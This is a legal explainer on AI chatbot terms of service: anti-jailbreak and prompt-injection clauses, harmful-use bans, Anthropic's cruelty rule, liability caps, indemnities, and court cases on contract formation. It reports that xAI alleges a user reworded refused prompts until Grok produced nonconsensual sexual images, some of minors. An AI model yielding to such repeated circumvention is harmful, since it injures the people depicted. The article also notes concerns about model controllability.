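# Terms of service that forbid manipulating AI models: deterrence, liability and safety research

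## What the terms forbid and what they are for

Terms of service are the contract that a company offers to everyone who uses its product. The companies behind the large AI chatbots (OpenAI with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude, Google with Gemini, Microsoft with Copilot, xAI with Grok) use it to cover matters like payment and age limits, and to govern what people do with the model, the trained program that writes the answers. Users promise not to use the model for fraud and not to trick it into ignoring the company's rules. Since November 12, 2026, users of Anthropic's models also promise not to subject them to sustained and pointless cruelty. The contracts also limit what the company owes if something goes wrong.

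Terms of service back up a model's technical safeguards. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop harmful output, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring accounts for signs of abuse. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce what its safeguards should block. The terms often list it alongside prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, so that the model acts on them.

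Safeguards sometimes fail, and they can't detect some kinds of misuse. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), a law review article, gives the example of a phishing email, which tries to trick its reader into handing over a password or money. Such an email can look identical to an innocent one and differ only in how the sender uses it, which a filter can't detect. Terms of service can at least prohibit that misuse.

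### How the documents fit together

The main contract usually has little detail on forbidden uses and refers to a usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, which lists them. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the policy part of the contract, so anyone who breaks Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also breaks the contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to comply with the company's usage policies, which has much the same effect. Public-access computers, websites and online platforms had such policies long before AI models did, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024).

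Microsoft has separate terms for the consumer version of Copilot (Microsoft, 2025). Copilot is also covered by the Microsoft Services Agreement, an umbrella contract with its own code of conduct. Microsoft revised that agreement with effect from September 30, 2026. Where the documents conflict, the Copilot terms take precedence. xAI's legal documents now use the name SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence.

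Business contracts contain much the same rules as consumer terms. OpenAI's business agreement repeats the consumer ban on bypassing safety measures almost word for word. Model makers also want their rules to cover the customers of businesses that build products on their models. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* for enterprises therefore require a business to hold its users to terms at least as protective of SpaceXSI. Anthropic's policy defines "users" to include the end users of other firms' products that integrate Claude, many of whom will never have seen the policy.

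Some developers release open models by publishing the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Anyone can then download the weights and run the model on their own machine, where the developer can't close accounts or monitor conversations. The developer can still attach a use policy to the license, the document that grants permission to use the weights. For example, Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a family of medical models, forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters and applies to "Model Derivatives" as well as the original models.

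Companies are more likely to publish these rules than to explain how they enforce them. In 2023, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models reviewed the policies of ten leading developers. The post *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Stanford CRFM, 2024) reports that all ten disclosed which uses they allowed and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the policy.

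### Bans on bypassing safeguards

Four kinds of clause matter for safety and liability: bans on bypassing safeguards, bans on harmful uses, bans on conduct toward the model itself, and clauses that allocate risk between company and user. (The terms also stop customers from training rival models on the output. Henderson and Lemley count that among the "less noble ends" of such contracts, and it has little to do with safety.)

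An anti-bypass clause forbids circumventing safeguards, whatever the user does with the result. All five companies have one. Google (2026) puts its clause in the general terms that also cover Search and Maps, and SpaceXSI (2026) includes one in its acceptable use policy.

| Company | What users may not do | Exception written into the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | none |
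| Anthropic | "Intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" | prior authorization from Anthropic |
| Google | "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection" | Google's own safety and bug testing programs |
| Microsoft | "prompt-based manipulation, 'jailbreaking', and other abuses" | none |
| SpaceXSI | "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" | members of an official red team, or written consent |

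(A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's blessing, to find the weak points.)

The wording differs in ways that could decide a case. Anthropic's clause requires intent, so a user who gets past a filter by accident has not broken it, and the policy adds that being blocked is not in itself a violation. OpenAI's clause does not mention intent. Microsoft's Copilot terms do not define "prompt-based manipulation," which, read literally, could cover a good deal of ordinary coaxing. SpaceXSI bans jailbreaking without qualification in one place and puts the exception for red teams and written consent in another, under a heading about respecting guardrails. A careful tester would want to have the written consent before relying on that exception.

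Any exceptions require the company's permission. No clause in the table exempts someone who, without that permission, tests a model in good faith and reports the result. This affects independent safety researchers most.

### Bans on harmful uses

The second kind of clause restricts what people do with the product. OpenAI's contract bans "any illegal, harmful, or abusive activity" and leaves most of the detail to separate policies. Anthropic's very long list of prohibited uses covers weapons, critical infrastructure, election interference, surveillance and plagiarism, among others. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXSI all prohibit uses involving the sexual exploitation of children, terrorism, fraud and self-harm.

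Outside that core, each company chooses what to prohibit according to its taste and business. Anthropic prohibits erotic chats, and Microsoft bars adult content from Copilot along with anything "otherwise disturbing or offensive". SpaceXSI has no general ban on sexual material, though it forbids sexualizing children and pornographic likenesses of people. Much of what these companies prohibit is legal. Anthropic also reserves the right to adjust its restrictions in contracts with certain governments if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

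One prompt can break an anti-bypass clause without breaking the harmful-use rules. Suppose a tester suspects that a chatbot's refusals are easy to bypass. She picks a question that any school chemistry book answers but the chatbot won't, writes a jailbreak, and gets the answer. She then reports the flaw to the company and deletes the text. She has hurt nobody and learned nothing dangerous, but she has bypassed a safety mitigation, which OpenAI's terms forbid. Under Google's ban on "adversarial prompting", she may have been in breach before the model answered.

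A fraudster can misuse a model without manipulating it or bypassing any safeguard. He can ask for a friendly reminder about an unpaid invoice, then send it to a thousand people who owe him nothing.

Real safety tests are often less clear-cut than the chemistry example, because testers want to know whether a filter stops harmful content. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits "generating or distributing" content that facilitates phishing or malware. On that wording, a tester who produces a sample to show that a filter fails also breaks the harmful-use rule, even if the sample never leaves the tester's computer. Google says it may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, among others, but it isn't obliged to.

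### Anthropic's rule against cruelty to its models

The third kind of clause has one clear example so far. Anthropic's usage policy, in an update announced on October 8, 2026, forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This ban, which drew the headlines, comes at the end of a list of cruel and abusive conduct, after promoting self-harm, bullying individuals and glorifying animal cruelty. Much of the update concerned people. *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026) reports tighter election rules ahead of the American midterms, and *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (Tech Times UK, 2026) lists further changes on deceptive campaigns, weapons, surveillance and high-risk applications. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXSI contain no counterpart to the ban on cruelty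 toward models.

Anthropic's ban covers only conduct that is abusive or cruel, sustained and needless, so a single outburst does not violate it. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company as having in mind only "extreme cases" of repeated cruelty with "no discernible purpose". According to Tech Times UK, the announcement exempts common expressions of frustration, challenges to the model's answers, dark creative themes and testing for research, and sets no precise threshold for when repeated behavior becomes a violation.

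Those exemptions are in the announcement but not in the clause itself, so a researcher relying on the policy's text would have to argue that abuse with a scientific purpose is not "needless". That seems a fair reading, and Anthropic has publicly endorsed the result. Under that reading, a researcher may study how Claude responds to insults. But if the insults are part of an attempt to break down Claude's refusals, the policy's anti-bypass clause also applies, and the researcher needs prior authorization.

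Claude has been able to end conversations with persistently abusive users since August 2025, and Tech Times UK reports that this will remain the primary means of enforcement on Claude.ai and in the coding tool Claude Code. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, noted that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users for breaking this rule, and Anthropic has not confirmed that it would. However, another part of the policy allows Anthropic to warn users, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, if it suspects any violation, with no exemption for this rule. The rule also binds people who use Claude through other companies' products, where the reported ability to end conversations does not apply.

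Anthropic's stated reason for the rule is model welfare, the idea that AI systems' interests might deserve some protection. The company presents the rule as an extension of its existing approach to abusive chats. It does not claim that Claude can suffer, and says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests count for their own sake.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, objects on two grounds. He argued that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). On that view, the rule protects nobody. His later objection is more serious. In December 2026 he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models will become very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters, as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's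 feelings* (2026). This objection applies only indirectly to the clause, because a contract term addressed to users does not by itself teach a model anything. It applies more directly to enforcement, where the model cuts off a user on its own judgment. However, ending a chat is a very small power, and the user can open a new one.

The cruelty rule adds little to what the other clauses already do to prevent harm to people. It is also an odd term for a contract, because it is unclear what Anthropic loses when a user breaks it.

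### Clauses that allocate risk

The fourth kind is the least read and, once lawyers are involved, possibly the most important. It has three parts.

All five companies disclaim warranties, which are legally binding promises about quality, and offer the service "as is". The Copilot terms of October 2025 went further and described the product as "for entertainment purposes only". When that line spread online, Microsoft dismissed it as outdated, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*.

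The terms also cap what the company can owe the user. OpenAI's cap is $100 or the last 12 months' fees for the service, whichever is greater. Anthropic's is $100 or six months' fees, and Google's is $200 or 12 months' fees. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers set it at $100 or the amount the user has paid. Under these clauses, someone who has paid $20 a month for two years could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google, $120 from Anthropic and $480 from SpaceXSI. Someone on a free account could recover at most $100, or $200 from Google. The Copilot terms state no figure. All these limits apply only as far as the law allows, and Google's and SpaceXSI's do not cover gross negligence or willful misconduct.

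The last clause is an indemnity, in which the user promises to pay the company's losses and legal costs arising from the user's conduct. OpenAI and Google require it only of businesses and organizations. Anthropic, Microsoft and SpaceXSI require it of everyone, including a teenager with a free Grok account. Anthropic's version covers even an "alleged breach" of the terms. None of the three caps what the user might have to pay, so on paper a person who could recover at most $100 from the company could have to pay its entire legal bill. Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI in turn indemnifies businesses that connect their software to its models against some claims that the output infringes intellectual property, unless they knew or should have known of the problem.

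### The jobs the terms are supposed to do

Companies and lawmakers claim three uses for all this.

Deterrence is the purpose that comes up in policy debates. When an American federal agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta pointed in part to the acceptable use policy of its Llama 2 model, which prohibits specific high-risk uses. California's AI Transparency Act goes further by requiring certain responsible-use terms to accompany models. Henderson and Lemley, who collected both examples, doubt that courts would enforce many such terms. The terms can deter users without a court's involvement, but only if users know the rule, expect the company to notice a breach, and care about the consequence, which is usually a suspended account.

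The terms also give a company grounds to act against a particular user. If the company proves a breach of contract, meaning that the user failed to do what a binding agreement requires, it can ask a court for damages (money to make up for a loss) or an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it). OpenAI's terms send most disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge, but they let either side go to court for an injunction against "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services".

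Companies depend less on their lists of forbidden conduct to cut off a user than one might expect. Google ties suspension to a material or repeated breach, a legal requirement, or conduct that causes harm or liability. Microsoft reserves the right to revoke access to Copilot at any time, without notice and at its sole discretion, unless the law prohibits it. A company with a clause like Microsoft's hardly needs a rule against jailbreaking to remove a jailbreaker, so the rule is more useful for explaining the decision afterwards or for suing.

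The terms' remaining purpose is to assign responsibility as well as disclaim it. SpaceXSI's consumer terms make the user responsible for the output and for "Agentic Actions", which are actions Grok takes on the user's behalf, such as sending messages or changing files. Microsoft makes users "solely responsible" for the actions they ask Copilot to take. Anthropic's policy now requires a qualified person to review a high-risk recommendation, such as a diagnosis or loan decision, before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it, and that person "remains responsible" for its accuracy. If the advice is wrong, Anthropic can point to a person who agreed to check it.

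The harmful-use lists can serve the same end, even when the person harmed is the user. The Copilot terms tell people not to use the product to harm themselves, and Anthropic's policy forbids soliciting methods of suicide. A user in crisis who asks for such methods has broken the contract, and if the family later sues, the company can try to use that breach in its defense. But someone who never used the chatbot, such as a person who loses their savings to the fake invoice, has not agreed to any cap or disclaimer and can sue the company as if the contract did not exist.

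## Whether a user has agreed to the terms

A company can enforce its terms only against people who agreed to them. Few users read the terms, and American courts don't require them to. Courts look at whether the website made the terms hard to miss and whether the user then did something that clearly showed agreement. Grok's sign-up page failed that test twice in 2026, when xAI was trying to enforce other clauses, but the same reasoning applies to a ban on jailbreaking.

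### The American test

State law decides whether a contract exists, so the details vary, but federal courts across the country apply much the same two-part test to websites. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for California and other western states, restated the test in August in a case about the alarm company SimpliSafe. The website has to give "reasonably conspicuous notice" of the terms, and the user has to take some action, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously shows agreement. If a user admits having seen the terms, the fonts and layout mostly stop mattering.

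The safest method for the company is to have users tick a box to accept the terms, which lawyers call "clickwrap". Courts often enforce these agreements because the user has expressly accepted the terms after a clear warning, according to the law firm Proskauer's review of recent rulings, *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026). The user doesn't have to open the document for the agreement to count.

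A link to the terms at the foot of the page is the weakest way to show that a user agreed. Under this method, called "browsewrap", the site treats anyone who uses it as having agreed. A court will usually want evidence that the user knew about the terms, or that the page gave enough notice for a reasonable person to look at them.

Much of the litigation concerns an intermediate arrangement called a "sign-in wrap", which places a notice near a button with words such as "By signing up, you agree to our Terms". The company argues that the user accepted the contract by clicking the button to create an account. Courts look at how close the notice is to the button, how legible it is, what else on the page competes for attention, and whether an ordinary user would expect a contract. Someone opening a lasting account has more reason to expect one than someone making a single purchase as a guest.

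Two appeals courts reached opposite results on such notices in 2026. In Tejon v. Zeus Networks, a video service showed subscribers two large red buttons with small gray text beneath them, and the Eleventh Circuit held that the terms did not bind the customer. In Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, the notice sat immediately below a button marked "Calculate", with the link in blue. The Sixth Circuit held that those terms did bind the user, though it called the question of conspicuousness "close". In Hoover v. Cleo AI, a Pennsylvania court reached different results for different plaintiffs. The company's 2019 screen linked to the terms but did not indicate which click would accept them, so pressing "Continue" did not count as acceptance. Two of the three plaintiffs had later pressed "I agree" on a 2025 screen, and the court held them to that agreement.

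### The rulings on Grok's screens

Austin Skaggs, a California resident, sued xAI in May 2026, alleging that the company disclosed Grok users' private queries to third parties. xAI asked the court to send the case to Texas, where its terms require users to sue. Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused on August 13. Skaggs had argued only that he never had notice of the Texas clause, not that it was unfair. Freeman agreed that he lacked notice after closely examining two screens.

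One was the sign-up page he used in September 2025. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes a black page headed "Create your account", with four stacked buttons for signing up through X, email, Apple or Google. Below them were a line for people who already had an account, then empty space, and at the very bottom a gray statement that by continuing, the user agreed to the terms of service and privacy policy. The names of the two documents were white and underlined.

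xAI called this "a prominent banner" directly beneath every sign-up button. Freeman was unimpressed. A user picks one of the four buttons, she reasoned, and from then on the other three are superfluous. Even a user who picks the lowest button next meets the line about existing accounts, which doesn't concern a newcomer, and would probably stop reading there. White links in light gray text hardly stood out, especially as the page's heading was white too. The only real color on the page was Google's logo, near the middle.

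The other screen was the chat page, with a notice that messaging Grok meant agreeing to the terms. xAI argued that Skaggs agreed to them again whenever he typed a question. Freeman accepted that this was more than browsewrap, because the notice tied agreement to a specific act. But the question box was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom, with nothing in between to draw the eye down. The links on this screen weren't even underlined.

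xAI did win one point. Skaggs had opened an account that Grok doesn't require, then used it repeatedly for questions about matters like his health and finances, so Freeman thought he should have expected some terms to apply. That didn't excuse the poor notice. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, called the page clearly deficient "in easily avoidable ways", and suggested putting the notice above the buttons or requiring a second click.

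The same sign-up page came before another judge in Rose v. X.AI. Devin Rose opened a free Grok account in March 2025 and later paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, the paid version. He alleges that xAI didn't make the automatic renewal clear and that he couldn't cancel. xAI asked to send the dispute to arbitration, but Judge Noël Wise refused on October 22, adopting Freeman's analysis of the page, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) reports. Wise wrote that after Rose clicked "Sign up with email", the second of four buttons, he "had no reason to continue reading". She contrasted the page with those in earlier Ninth Circuit cases, where users had to tick a box or press a button acknowledging the terms.

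Goldman, in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (2026), doubts that those earlier cases were as decisive as Wise suggested. He also points out a weakness she did not address, which is that the notice refers to "continuing" while the buttons are labeled "Sign up with", so a user could fairly wonder whether the two mean the same thing.

### Why the reasoning could defeat an anti-bypass clause

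Neither judge had to consider jailbreaking. But the ban on it is in the same contract as the Texas and arbitration clauses, and a new Grok user's click accepts either all of them or none. If xAI sued Rose for jailbreaking Grok, he could raise the same defense he raised in October. xAI could also face that defense in xAI v. Harwood, which Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

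If notice of the terms were weak, the company would also lose the protection of its liability cap and indemnity, because a user who never accepted the terms did not agree to those clauses.

The argument has limits. Other judges don't have to follow these two, whose rulings cover only Grok's layout, not ChatGPT's or Claude's. Companies can also fix the problem easily. Rob Freund, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, pointed out that a compulsory checkbox would have spared xAI the whole inquiry. And people who set out to jailbreak a chatbot often know that its rules forbid it. Someone who posts screenshots of the policy next to screenshots of the jailbreak will struggle to claim ignorance. Unfortunately, so will a careful safety researcher who reads the terms first and quotes them in her paper, which makes her easier to hold to the contract than someone who never read them.

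### When the terms change

Anthropic's rule against cruelty took effect in November 2026, long after many of its users had signed up. Companies usually deal with this through a clause that lets them revise the terms and treats continued use as acceptance, but it is unsettled whether such a clause is enforceable.

On October 15, 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in Chen v. X Corp. that X's updated terms bound a user, partly because he had clicked "Got It" on a pop-up announcing them. The user, Chen, had no lawyer. Goldman questions whether "Got it" means "I accept", because nothing in the pop-up indicated this.

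xAI made the same argument against three X users in a proposed class action in San José over sexualized images that Grok allegedly made of them. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* reports that, according to xAI, each of them clicked "Got it" twice and kept using the site. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, and that one plaintiff joined in March 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to future revisions. In September the judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

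A clause that the company can rewrite at will may be unenforceable even if the user ticked a box to accept it. In Trimble v. Entrata, tenants had to tick a box before paying their rent online. The terms let the company change the contract without notice and bound tenants to the new version as soon as they visited the site. A majority of the Fourth Circuit panel held in August 2026 that this made the arbitration clause "illusory" under Maryland law, meaning that the company had made no real promise. Goldman considers such a change clause toxic to the entire contract.

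Anthropic announced its new rule five weeks before the rule took effect, which should help show that users agreed to it. In Doe v. X Corp. (2025), a court enforced X's revised terms after X had displayed a banner about them for a month. But Anthropic would have to prove notice to the particular user, which is not the same as an announcement on its website.

### xAI's suit against Ashley St. Clair

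Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with xAI's founder, Elon Musk, sued the company in New York in January 2026, alleging that Grok produced sexualized images of her without her consent. xAI almost immediately sued her in Texas. St. Clair had an X account, and X's terms require users to bring disputes in Texas. xAI claims that she broke the contract by suing in New York.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex, is taking*, St. Clair replied that the terms don't apply because her case concerns images made of her without her consent, not her own use of X. The objection is natural, since someone who opens an account to post messages doesn't expect to be agreeing on where she can sue over what strangers do to her photographs. The New York court nevertheless enforced the Texas clause on June 23. St. Clair had conceded that she had seen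 the terms, and Freeman relied on that concession when she distinguished the ruling in Skaggs's case.

St. Clair petitioned the Second Circuit, the appeals court above the New York court, to intervene. In July the New York judge refused to pause the transfer while the petition was pending, finding that St. Clair had not shown it was likely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

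The Texas suit raises the further question of whether a person who files elsewhere has breached the terms and owes the company anything. A court can send a case to Texas without deciding that. In April, St. Clair asked the Texas court to throw out xAI's claim, which she called "jurisdictional bullying", according to Curley (2026), *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says*. In August, xAI urged the court to let the suit proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. The court issued an order on October 20, and Goldman groups the case with Rose and Chen as a dispute over the formation of X's terms.

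### Minors

In most American states, a minor who makes a contract can cancel it at any time before turning 18 or within a reasonable period afterwards. Such a contract is "voidable", meaning it stands until the minor cancels it. Only the minor has this right, so the company can't use the user's age to escape its own promises.

California also treats a few kinds of contract with minors as void from the start, so the minor doesn't have to cancel them. A parent of two children in Hawaii is trying to use this rule against OpenAI. The parent's proposed class action, filed on October 13, 2026, alleges that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law, Bot Mutiny reports.

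Courts are reluctant to let a minor keep using a service while rejecting some of its terms. In E.K.D. v. Facebook (2012), a federal court in Illinois held teenagers to a clause requiring disputes to be heard in California courts, because they had kept using the site. A 16-year-old who wants to escape an anti-bypass clause may therefore have to give up the account. Some states also deny the right to void a contract to minors who lied about their age, which is easy to do when a service asks only for a date of birth.

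If a minor dies, California law lets the heirs void the minor's contract. Families might therefore be able to void a company's terms if it relies on them in a case like Raine v. OpenAI, which the parents of a 16-year-old brought after his death.

### What European law adds

European consumers who tick a box to accept terms are not necessarily bound by all of them. Under the European Union's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The rest of the contract remains binding if it can work without that term. Britain has a similar rule in its Consumer Rights Act 2015. American courts can refuse to enforce "unconscionable" terms, but unconscionability is usually harder to prove than unfairness.

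The directive lists examples of terms that may be unfair. One is a limit on a company's liability for death or personal injury, so a $100 cap looks weak if someone has been hurt. Another is a right to end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice unless there are serious grounds, which makes Microsoft's reserved right to revoke Copilot access without notice look weak too. The EU's Court of Justice held in Océano Grupo (2000) that a standard term sending all disputes to the seller's home court was unfair, so xAI would have trouble using its Texas clause against a consumer in Madrid.

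An anti-bypass clause has a better chance of being upheld, because it barely restricts ordinary users and the company has an obvious reason for it. But the directive requires unclear terms to be read in the consumer's favor, so Microsoft's ban on "prompt-based manipulation" might be narrowed to something close to jailbreaking. These protections cover people acting outside their trade or profession, so a researcher who tests models for a living may not qualify.

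### One jailbreak, five people

Suppose an American chatbot company makes people tick a box accepting its terms when they open an account. Visitors can also chat without an account, and small print at the bottom of their screen mentions the terms. Businesses connect their software to the model with keys, which are long passwords that identify the customer to bill. Four people each use the same jailbreak to make the chatbot write a fake letter from a bank, then send the letter out. A fifth person receives one of the letters and loses $5,000.

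The first user is an adult who ticked the box to accept the terms, so they bind her even if she never opened them. She broke the anti-bypass clause when she used the jailbreak and the ban on fraud when she used the letter. She can still challenge particular clauses as unfair or illusory, but she can't plausibly deny having agreed.

The second is a visitor without an account. He is in a better position than Skaggs, who chose to open an optional account, which was one reason to expect terms. If the visitor came once and never saw the small print, the company probably has no contract with him. That could change if the company moved the notice right next to the message box or proved that he had read the terms.

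The third user is 15 and ticked the same box as the adult. The terms bind her until she disowns them, which she will probably do if the company sues. She may still lose her account, and disowning the contract is not a defense to a fraud charge.

The fourth user stole a business customer's key. Unless he has his own account, he never saw a sign-up page or agreed to the terms. The company's contract is with the key's owner, and such contracts commonly make customers responsible for activity on their accounts, so the terms may cause more trouble for the victim than for the thief. The company needs some other law to act against the thief. Microsoft used hacking statutes when it sued over stolen customer keys.

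The person who lost $5,000 did not agree to the terms by opening a letter, so they don't bind her. To recover her money from the company, she would still have to show that it was legally at fault. If she has an account with the same company, it may invoke her own contract in a dispute about what somebody else did, as happened to St. Clair. One of the four plaintiffs in the San José class action, a woman from South Carolina, doesn't have that problem, because nobody alleges that she uses X. xAI could point to "Got it" clicks by the other three.

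## Suing a user for breaking the terms

On July 14, 2026, xAI sued a Grok user over images that Grok had made for him. The defendant, Terry Wayne Harwood, is a 67-year-old South Carolina man who was already facing criminal charges there. Stanciuc described the case as apparently the first that an AI company had brought against a user over its own system's output. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, called it one of the first such cases over explicit material. xAI had also sued Ashley St. Clair six months earlier, but over where she filed her lawsuit, not her use of Grok.

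### The allegations against Harwood

xAI alleges that Harwood uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children to two accounts between December 8, 2025 and February 18, 2026, and asked Grok for sexual images and videos of them, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. The company says that he opened the accounts under false identities, and that the people in the photographs neither knew nor consented. South Carolina's attorney general announced his arrest in March, on eight counts of sexual exploitation of a minor.

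According to xAI, Grok refused on "numerous occasions", and Harwood kept submitting altered prompts to get around the refusals. This is central to the company's case. xAI doesn't deny that Grok can make such images, but argues that the safeguards worked and that a determined man defeated them, which would put the blame on him. But if a persistent amateur could get past the safeguards by rewording his requests, as Stanciuc observed, it is fair to ask whether xAI should have released the product.

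In its complaint, xAI accuses Harwood of having "manipulated Grok", but the two breaches it specifies are of rules against harmful use. One rule forbids using Grok to violate a person's privacy or right of publicity, the right to control how others exploit one's name or likeness. The other forbids sexualizing or exploiting children. xAI mentions the bypassing mainly as part of its account of how he broke these rules. This is sensible drafting because any judge will understand why a company bans such images. It also means that xAI could win without the court deciding whether a ban on jailbreaking is enforceable by itself.

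xAI wants an unspecified sum in damages and a permanent injunction to keep Harwood off Grok. It also wants the court to declare that he broke the terms, according to Quartz (2026), and to make him pay the cost of defending any lawsuits his victims bring against the company. Harwood had not publicly responded to the suit in July, and the case appears to be still pending in early December 2026.

### The indemnity clause in use

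The request about victims' lawsuits relies on the indemnity in xAI's terms, which applies to claims and costs "arising out of or in any way related to" a person's use of Grok, their content or their violation of the terms. It specifically covers other people's claims for invasion of privacy and for harm caused by what the user generates. If one of the people in the photographs won a million dollars from xAI, the company could bill Harwood for that amount and its own legal fees.

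Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, criticized the suit in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). He had found no sign of Harwood's victims suing xAI, so it was unclear to him what the company hoped to gain from the indemnity. He has long argued that users, rather than platforms, should be liable for what users do with a platform, but he couldn't recall a platform suing a user for using its tools. He thought it very wrong for xAI to ask one user to pay while its complaint left out the company's part in building and promoting Grok. In January, when Grok users were "undressing" people in photographs, Musk had joined in with a picture of himself and called the result "perfect".

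Masnick also pointed out that xAI's contract argument isn't limited to crimes. He's right, and the indemnity is even broader, because it covers losses related to any "access to or use of" Grok, whether or not the user broke the terms. Suppose a user asks for a harmless joke about a local politician, and Grok adds a false accusation of bribery. If the politician sues xAI, the user may have to pay the company's costs despite having followed every rule.

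A court might not read the clause so generously. Courts often decline to decide who should pay for a lawsuit that nobody has filed. Texas law, if it governs the contract, creates a more serious problem for xAI. In Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that an indemnity covers a company's own negligence only if the contract specifically states this. The court later applied the same rule to the cost of defending against negligence claims. The clause quoted in xAI's complaint does not mention xAI's own negligence. xAI would most want the indemnity if a victim sued it for carelessly releasing a dangerous product, but Harwood could argue that the indemnity doesn't apply to such a lawsuit.

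### Proving the breach and the loss

xAI first has to show that Harwood agreed to the terms. Two California judges have found the notice on Grok's sign-up page too faint, though the Texas judge, Reed O'Connor, doesn't have to follow their rulings. If Harwood did accept the contract, giving a false name wouldn't release him from it.

He may never raise the point. Someone facing criminal charges has good reason to say as little as possible in a civil case, since prosecutors could use his answers. If he doesn't respond, xAI can ask for a default judgment, in which the court accepts xAI's factual allegations as true. xAI would still have to prove how much money it lost. But nobody would have argued that the terms are unenforceable, so the judgment would be a poor precedent for suing someone who contests the suit.

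The breach itself should be easy to prove if the allegations are true. It might be harder to prove under an anti-bypass clause alone, because people reword refused requests all the time, often when the request was harmless and the refusal was a mistake. A court would have to decide when asking again becomes jailbreaking.

Loss is harder to prove. xAI says that Harwood exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage". But a risk of being sued is not yet a loss, and contract law generally compensates only for losses that a company can prove with reasonable certainty. xAI would also have to separate the reputational damage done by Harwood's images from the damage done by other Grok images and by Musk's jokes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images between late December and early January, including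 around 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI could more easily prove the cost of investigating Harwood's accounts, but that is likely to be small.

He may also be unable to pay, since he is 67 and has a criminal case to defend. His victims may seek compensation from him too, so any money xAI collected could leave less for them.

The injunction may be more useful to xAI than the damages. If Harwood did use false identities, he could get around an account ban by inventing another identity, but defying an injunction is contempt of court, which can lead to fines or jail. xAI might also value the declaration, which would be a court's finding that the user broke the rules. Stanciuc noted that the lawsuit produces "a defendant who is not xAI" while the company faces legal action in London, Baltimore and Paris. However, Harwood's victims aren't parties to the Texas case, so a ruling there wouldn't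 stop them from blaming xAI in their own lawsuits.

### What an AI company owns

A defendant might also raise copyright preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to private copyright. Contract claims arise under state law, so the rule can defeat some of them. The defense would probably fail in a case about abusive images, but it matters a great deal for other terms, because AI companies own less of what they provide than most people assume.

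An ordinary software company can often enforce its license through copyright law, because copying the program without permission is infringement and the company gives permission only on certain conditions. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies mostly can't do this, because they probably have no copyright in the model's outputs or its weights, the two things they most want to control.

A company would have difficulty claiming copyright in its model's outputs because American copyright requires a human author. In 2023 guidance, the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. If someone asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes and wording, so the person who typed the request isn't its author. The company that trained the model has an even weaker claim, since it didn't know anyone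 would ask for such a poem. Most companies also assign the user whatever rights they might have in the output.

Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Henderson and Lemley contrast the weights with object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which copyright does protect. A compiler produces object code from a program that a person wrote, but nobody writes an equivalent program for the weights. The weights also look like a functional procedure, and copyright doesn't cover procedures.

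A company could argue that its model is a compressed collection of works, some of which it owns. But authors and publishers make much the same argument when they sue AI companies for copying their books. The software that runs a model is easier to protect, but users can replace it with other software that does the same job.

### ProCD and X Corp. v. Bright Data

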